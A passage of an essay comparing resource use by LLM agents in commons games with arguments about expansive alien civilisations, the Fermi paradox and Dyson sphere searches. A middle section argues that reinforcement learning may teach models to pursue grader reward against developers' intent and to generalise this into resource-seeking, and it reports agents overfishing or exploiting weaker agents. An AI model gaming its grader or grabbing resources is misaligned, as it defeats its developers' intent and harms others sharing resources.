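In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents shared a GovSim fishery, and each needed seven units of fish per round. In some runs, they could write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. When fish were plentiful, allowing laws raised the share of runs in which the group lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved from 52.5 to 75 percent, but the increase was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. When the lake shrank until it could feed only four of them, the share was 2.5 percent with laws and zero without.

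Two changes each raised the success rate from 2.5 percent to 27.5 percent, or 11 of 40 runs. The first let the agents reason for longer before deciding, and all 11 successful groups removed members. The second gave the group a treasury of 100 units, enough to cover the shortage of at most 7 units a round, or 84 over the whole game, without removing anyone. With the treasury, 10 of the 11 successful groups kept all five members.

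### Whether abler models take less

Models differ in training as well as ability, so letting the same model reason for longer is a cleaner test than comparing different models. The results are mixed. In the energy experiment, Gemini's reserve averaged 46 percent below the level at which it refilled fastest, and longer reasoning reduced that gap to 10 percent. Longer reasoning made no significant difference to GPT or Grok. *Corrupted by Reasoning*, a 2025 paper on games in which players decide how much to contribute to a common fund, found that models built for extended reasoning cooperated less than ordinary ones.

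A reasoning model did best in part of an experiment reported in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025). The agents had to learn from experience how fishing affected the lake. They could punish one another, learn from agents that had done well, and vote on a shared norm. Each run lasted up to 50 rounds but ended early if an agent starved or the fish ran out.

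When fish grew back quickly, groups of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model, often survived for close to 50 rounds. Groups of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o usually lasted about 30, perhaps because they fished too cautiously. The choice of model explained 28 percent of the variation in survival time, while the agents' initial selfishness or altruism explained 2 percent.

Groups that could neither learn from successful members nor vote lasted 16 rounds on average. Those that could only learn lasted 18, and those that could only vote lasted 27. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents may copy whoever has done well in the short term, which can spread overfishing before its effects appear.

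Newer models did not consistently deplete the resource less in these studies. GPT-4o sustained the resource in about half of its GovSim runs but in every run of Borah's game among equals, so we can't measure progress by comparing an old model's score in one game with a new model's score in another. In Borah's experiment, GPT-5 matched GPT-4o among equals and did worse as a king.

### Training as an incentive

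*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models played competitive games in similar ways, close to what game theory recommends, but differed much more in how far they cooperated and trusted others. The company that made a model explained more of this variation than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation. This fits the idea that minds with similar strategic skill can have different goals, and that training helps to determine those goals.

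Companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a person or program scores the model's attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The scores can reward something the designers didn't want, just as bonuses for Soviet whalers rewarded the weight of the catch even when the whales were rotten.

A model might also learn to seek high scores in general, by working out what its grader rewards even when its users or developers want something else. The same training can make a model more capable, so its ability and its tendency to seek high scores could grow together.

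More varied training might strengthen this tendency, because it could favour strategies that work in many environments over tricks that work in only one. As a simplified example, suppose a model practises on 1,000 tasks, and each success strengthens the strategy behind it by one point. If every task is the same puzzle, a trick specific to that puzzle can gain up to 1,000 points, as many as the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. If every task is a different puzzle, each trick can gain at most one point, but the general strategy can still gain 1,000.

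This could revive the intelligence view, because varied training also makes models capable in many situations. If varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, and resources are useful almost everywhere, then most agents that are highly capable might learn to seek resources. The cause would still be an incentive in training, as in the incentives view, but hardly any intelligent agent could avoid that incentive. Something similar might be true of animals that evolved to survive in many habitats.

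The argument is weakest where it moves from seeking high scores to seeking resources. Which strategies work everywhere depends on what the environments reward. If taking from others lowered the score in every task, leaving their property alone would work everywhere too. AI developers can design tasks like this, but nobody designs the conditions in which extraterrestrials evolve. An agent that learns restraint only among equals might also abandon it when it meets someone weaker, as most of the models did when Borah made one of them king.

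### Human habits and imaginary fish

These models learned from human writing, which includes many stories about greedy kings and ruined fisheries, so they are not an independent second example of intelligence. Some of their greedy behavior may be copied from ours. Borah tested one version of this worry by renaming the king "Agent D" and the peasant "Agent A". GPT-4o still preserved the pool and GPT-4o mini still emptied it, so the word "king" didn't cause their behavior. But a model could have learned from people how to treat those with less power, even when the roles have neutral names.

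The games were also small. Most had between three and 20 agents, a single resource and no more than 50 rounds. Willis and colleagues used hundreds of agents, but allowed them only two actions and no conversation. Many of the 2026 studies used small, cheap models that are far less capable than the best current systems. But Willis and colleagues mention a similar problem outside the laboratory, where programs competing to download training data for AI have overloaded some small code-hosting websites and taken them offline.

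The experiments take place only in text, so no fish die, and an agent that "starves" just stops taking part. In one of Rehm's tests, adding one sentence to the instructions could raise how often agents approved their own removal from 2.5 to 91 percent. This suggests that the agents lacked the stable desire to survive that an evolved animal would probably have.

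## What the absence of visible alien civilisations shows

Extraterrestrials would be a more independent test than AI agents, which learn from us. If intelligence inherently led to unlimited expansion and were common, we should be able to see the results, but astronomers have found none.

### Hart's argument

The argument from this absence comes from the astronomer Michael Hart, although people usually credit it to Fermi. In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975), Hart concluded that the galaxy contains few other advanced civilisations, if any. Universe Today's *Beyond “Fermi’s Paradox” II* points out that Fermi only asked a question. He thought that aliens might exist but be unable to travel between the stars, or might never have found Earth.

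Hart imagined humans sending expeditions to the 100 nearest stars, all within about 20 light-years, and the colonies there sending out expeditions of their own. If the frontier advanced at a tenth of the speed of light, it would cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years. The galaxy's disc is about 10 billion years old, which is long enough for this to happen about 15,000 times. Estimates that assume slower expansion run to 100 million years, a hundredth of the disc's age.

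Applied to the intelligence view, the argument has four premises:

1. Intelligent species are common in the galaxy, and many are far older than ours.
2. Intelligent species expand without limit.
3. The older ones have had time to reach us.
4. If they had reached us, we would have noticed.

We have seen no sign of alien civilisations, so at least one premise is false. Intelligence may be rare, intelligent species may not expand, or the expanding ones may not have reached us yet. Aliens might also be hiding from us, as the zoo hypothesis proposes. Hart thought advanced civilisations were rare. He rejected explanations based on what aliens choose to do because a single exception could have colonised the galaxy, and Hanson rejected them for much the same reason.

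### The sustainability solution

Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, reject the premise that intelligent species expand without limit. They summarise the usual argument roughly as follows: if extraterrestrials exist, they are probably here; if they are here, we would probably observe them; we don't, so they don't exist. They then replace "extraterrestrials" with "a fast-growing civilisation":

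- If a fast-growing civilisation exists, it is here.
- If it is here, we observe it.
- We don't observe it.
- So no fast-growing civilisation exists.

The new conclusion allows for civilisations that grow slowly and for those that grew fast and collapsed. Haqq-Misra and Baum add that even this conclusion isn't proven, because we may have missed signs of aliens. A probe a few metres across could be sitting unnoticed in the asteroid belt.

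Haqq-Misra and Baum, like Hart, draw their evidence from human history. Hart expected aliens to colonise the galaxy "as we have explored and colonized the Earth". Haqq-Misra and Baum reply that exponential growth on Earth can't last because the planet's matter and sunlight are limited, and they cite Easter Island (Rapa Nui) as a society that declined after using up its resources. They also point out that some societies never grew fast, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert, who are as intelligent as anyone else. World population growth is slowing too. They expected the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2075, while the United Nations' 2024 projection puts the peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

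Both societies they name are disputed examples. The genetic study of Rapa Nui described earlier found no sign of a population collapse before the slave raids of the 1860s. Anthropologists have disagreed about the San of the Kalahari since the 1980s. Edwin Wilmsen argued in 1989 that the San had traded with and worked for cattle herders for centuries, and that their way of life partly reflected poverty. Richard Lee, who had lived with the !Kung in the 1960s, maintained that some groups had remained independent hunter-gatherers until recently. If Wilmsen is right, the !Kung's slow growth may have resulted as much from their neighbours' power as from their own restraint.

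Even undisputed examples of societies that did not expand would show only that intelligent people can live that way. Humans still settled nearly the whole Earth because other societies did expand.

Growth that is slow for a human society can be very fast for a galaxy. To spread from one star to 100 billion, a civilisation has to double the number of stars it occupies about 37 times. Over 10 billion years, that is one doubling every 270 million years. The human population doubled about every 1,400 years in the first 8,000 years after farming began.

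Even slow ships could spread a civilisation across the galaxy. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (Kipping and Lewis, 2024) cites a model in which ships travelling at 30 kilometres per second, less than twice the speed of Voyager 1, fill the galaxy within about a billion years. The stars' own motion helps spread the settlers. So a long-lived civilisation would have to stop expanding almost completely, or have started recently, to remain unnoticed.

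Each new star also brings new matter and light, so the limits of one planet don't settle how far a civilisation can spread. It might colonise the galaxy quickly and then live sustainably on what it had. Haqq-Misra and Baum accept that this is possible, but say the absence of a galactic civilisation suggests that it hasn't happened. Their solution needs to explain why it hasn't, and the absence alone doesn't do that.

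Expansion might also stop because some colonies lose interest. Haqq-Misra and Baum mention a model in which settlement spreads in clusters and then halts. As a simplified example, suppose each settled world founds 0.9 new colonies on average. The home planet and all its descendants will then number

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + ... = 10

on average, and the expansion will end. If each world founds 1.1 colonies, the expansion may never end. A fairly small difference in enthusiasm could therefore decide whether a civilisation fills ten worlds or a galaxy. But if some colonies are keener than others and their descendants inherit this, the selection in Hanson's 1998 model could push the average back above 1.

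In *The Grass of the Universe*, Likavčan (2025) infers from the sustainability solution that any alien society that lasts will tend to have an economy that doesn't grow. Papagiannis drew a similar conclusion from the difficulty of moving resources between stars. The absence of visible alien civilisations can't confirm this conclusion, because we would also see none if there were no alien economies.

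The sustainability solution counts against endless expansion, but it is compatible with intelligent species usually destroying their surroundings. Haqq-Misra and Baum describe "graveyard" civilisations that collapsed on one planet, across a solar system or throughout the galaxy, and suggest looking for their abandoned probes and automatic transmitters. Some of these civilisations might have ruined every planet they settled.

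### Expanders that have not arrived

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, assume that a few civilisations do expand without limit, and try to work out where they are. They call these civilisations "grabby". A grabby civilisation spreads at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it occupies, and stops only when it meets another. The model has three parameters:

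- how often grabby civilisations appear;
- how fast they expand;
- a power, *n*, which describes how their chance of appearing rises with time.

Life may have to get through several very unlikely steps before it produces a civilisation. If there are *n* such steps, the chance of completing them all by time *t* is proportional to *tⁿ*. With *n* = 6, doubling the available time makes success 64 times as likely.

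Hanson and colleagues estimate *n* from Earth's history. If all the steps are hard, each step and the time left over at the end should average about 5.4/(*n* + 1) billion years. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which suggests that *n* is about 12.5. Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left before Earth becomes too hostile, which suggests that *n* is about 3.9. They use 6 in their model as a cautious middle estimate and consider anything from 3 to 12 plausible.

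"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates how often grabby civilisations appear by assuming that the present is a typical time for one to begin. It estimates how fast they expand from the fact that we don't see any. On these estimates, grabby civilisations now control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume. Each would eventually hold between about 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

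We could fail to see such enormous civilisations if they arrive soon after their light does. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, we would first see a civilisation that starts a billion light-years away after a billion years. If it spreads at a tenth of the speed of light, it arrives nine billion years later, leaving plenty of time for observers like us to see it coming. At 90 percent of the speed of light, it arrives only about 110 million years after it becomes visible. In the model, a civilisation like ours can arise only before the colonists arrive, so at that speed most such civilisations would see an empty sky. Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light.

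The model of "grabby" civilisations, which expand and take over the space around them, uses an expansion speed chosen to fit the empty sky, so the empty sky isn't independent evidence for it. The main evidence is that humans seem to have appeared early. Many small stars will shine for hundreds or thousands of times as long as the Sun. If life can develop around them, and its chances rise steeply with time, most civilisations should appear long after today. Grabby civilisations would explain our early date because they will soon fill the universe and leave no room for later civilisations to appear. Our early date is much less puzzling if nearly all planets around small stars are uninhabitable, perhaps because of the stars' violent flares.

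We cannot infer from the model how intelligent species usually behave, because its map of the universe depends only on how often grabby civilisations appear. If there is one in every million galaxies, the map is the same whether it is the only civilisation there or one of a million. Hanson and colleagues calculate that, with *n* = 6, we should expect another civilisation ever to have existed in our galaxy only if there are more than 10,000 quiet civilisations for every grabby one. To expect one that is active now, the ratio would have to be more than 10 million to one, assuming that each quiet civilisation lasts a million years. They find such ratios discouraging, since they would mean that humans also have almost no chance of spreading through space, but the model doesn't rule them out.

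A civilisation can be grabby without killing the inhabitants of every planet. Hanson and colleagues say that a grabby civilisation might let others arise inside its territory, though they leave these out of their calculations because a civilisation that arose there could see that it was inside another's territory.

### Looking for waste heat

A civilisation that never left its own star might still be visible if it used enough energy. In 1960, the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that astronomers look for the heat from what are now called Dyson spheres. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) explains that he meant a swarm of separate collectors, since a solid shell would be very unstable. Either design would give off waste heat, unless the civilisation stored the energy or sent it away in some other form.

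A complete Dyson sphere would hide its star's visible light and glow in the infrared. At 300 kelvin, about the temperature of a warm day, it would be brightest at a wavelength of about 10 micrometres, 20 times the Sun's peak wavelength. A sphere around the Sun would need a radius about 1.7 times Earth's distance from the Sun to radiate all of the Sun's energy at that temperature. *Dyson spheres on H-R diagram* (2026) predicts that a sphere's spectrum would be smooth, without the features that silicates and other minerals produce in the spectrum of natural dust. A partial sphere would let some starlight through and add a fainter infrared glow.

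Astronomers can search whole galaxies for the waste heat that civilisations would give off. NASA's Wide-field Infrared Survey Explorer (WISE) mapped the sky in the infrared and produced resolved images of about 100,000 galaxies. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* found none in which a civilisation could be turning more than 85 percent of the starlight into heat at these wavelengths. Only 50 were bright enough in the infrared for a civilisation to be converting more than half, and dust warmed by young stars can produce the same glow.

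If the survey would have caught every galaxy above the 85 percent limit, finding none in 100,000 means such galaxies are probably rarer than about 3 in 100,000. This is strong evidence against civilisations that routinely use nearly all their galaxies' starlight. It is much weaker evidence about moderate ones, because a civilisation that used 1 percent of its galaxy's starlight, equal to the entire output of about a billion stars, would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary dust.

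### Ten stars that looked promising

Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University, searched about five million stars within 1,000 light-years for partial Dyson spheres. In 2024, Matías Suazo and colleagues announced seven candidates, all of them small, cool stars known as M dwarfs. Their extra infrared light would fit structures that absorb 7 to 17 percent of each star's output.

Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, studied these seven candidates and three weaker ones. All ten seemed to be ordinary, mature stars, so the heat was unlikely to come from the dusty discs that surround many young stars. Its source remained unexplained.

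*Project Hephaistos* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, July 2026) reported James Webb Space Telescope observations of two Dyson sphere candidates, D and E. Each star has a distant galaxy almost directly behind it, about one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree) away. WISE can't separate objects that close, so it had recorded each star and galaxy as one source. At 15 micrometres, the galaxy provides about 98 percent of the light from candidate D and 90 percent from candidate E. Any Dyson sphere would have been far too small to appear as a separate object in the images, and neither star shows any clear excess heat of its own.

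Suazo and colleagues had considered this kind of accident and thought it could explain only a few of their candidates. They estimated that about 12 stars in a million would have a suitable galaxy close enough to contaminate WISE's measurements. Multiplying this by the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths gives 2.4 cases. But some of those stars may have been detectable only because a galaxy was adding its light, and multiplying by all five million stars gives 60. Zackrisson and colleagues consider 60 unrealistic too, because other checks would have removed many of these cases, but the difference shows how much the first estimate depended on which stars were counted.

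Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, checked older images and radio surveys for the other candidates. The candidates' status after these studies is as follows.

| Candidate | Status |
|---|---|
| D and E | James Webb found a background galaxy behind each |
| G | Radio telescopes had already found a background galaxy |
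| B and C | Strong evidence of a background galaxy |
| A | A radio source suggests one; James Webb observations should settle it |
| H and J | Possible background objects, but no clear match |
| F and I | No likely background object found so far |

Ren and colleagues had found no clear contamination of candidates D and E, just as with F and I, which may seem the most promising. Background galaxies are now the leading explanation for all ten candidates, according to Korn and colleagues, and more observations are under way. Even if all ten are galaxies, some of the five million stars might still have Dyson spheres, because the project rejected many stars whose infrared light could have come from dust.

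### What silence rules out

We can compare rarity and restraint with a calculation. If *N* civilisations arose early and close enough for us to notice their expansion, and each had an independent chance *p* of expanding, the probability that we would see none is (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

| Civilisations (*N*) | Chance that each expands (*p*) | Chance of an empty sky |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.004% |
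| 1,000 | 0.01% | 90% |
| 10 | 1% | 90% |

The absence of visible alien civilisations rules out the first row, in which civilisations are common and always expand, and makes the second very unlikely. We can't use it to choose between the last two, because a galaxy with many civilisations that hardly ever expand looks the same as one with few civilisations that expand a little more often.

Nor can it tell us whether civilisations are rare because few begin or because they soon end. Kipping and Lewis imagine a fixed number of sites where a civilisation could live. If *r* is the rate at which civilisations appear at empty sites, divided by the rate at which existing ones disappear, the share of occupied sites settles at

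*r*/(1 + *r*).

When *r* is 100, 99 percent of the sites are occupied, and when it is 1/100, only 1 percent are. Kipping and Lewis argue that *r* could have almost any size, so the galaxy is probably either nearly full or nearly empty, and it doesn't look full. Their conclusion assumes that, before looking, we should consider every order of magnitude of *r* equally likely. But even an exact value of *r* could fit very different histories. If an empty site produces a civilisation every 10 billion years on average and each lasts a million years, *r* is 1/10,000. It is also 1/10,000 if an empty site produces one every 100 million years and each destroys itself after 10,000 years.

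Civilisations might also stay at home because other stars are too far away to reach. If Fermi was right to doubt that anyone can travel between the stars, *p* would be close to zero even for the greediest species, and their failure to expand wouldn't be due to restraint. The default version of the intelligence view could then still be true.

Our own existence may make the absence of aliens nearby less informative. If expanding civilisations take over every habitable planet they reach, new species can arise only in places that none has reached, so they will always find their surroundings empty. Distant galaxies are better evidence because they could be full of aliens without preventing us from existing. The infrared surveys therefore count against common, expansive civilisations more clearly than the absence of aliens on Earth does, unless the aliens spread at nearly the speed of light.

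These searches also look only for expansion and very heavy energy use, not for damage to a home planet. Humans have driven many of Earth's large animal species to extinction while using about one part in 20 trillion of the Sun's output, far too little for a survey like WISE to detect from another star.
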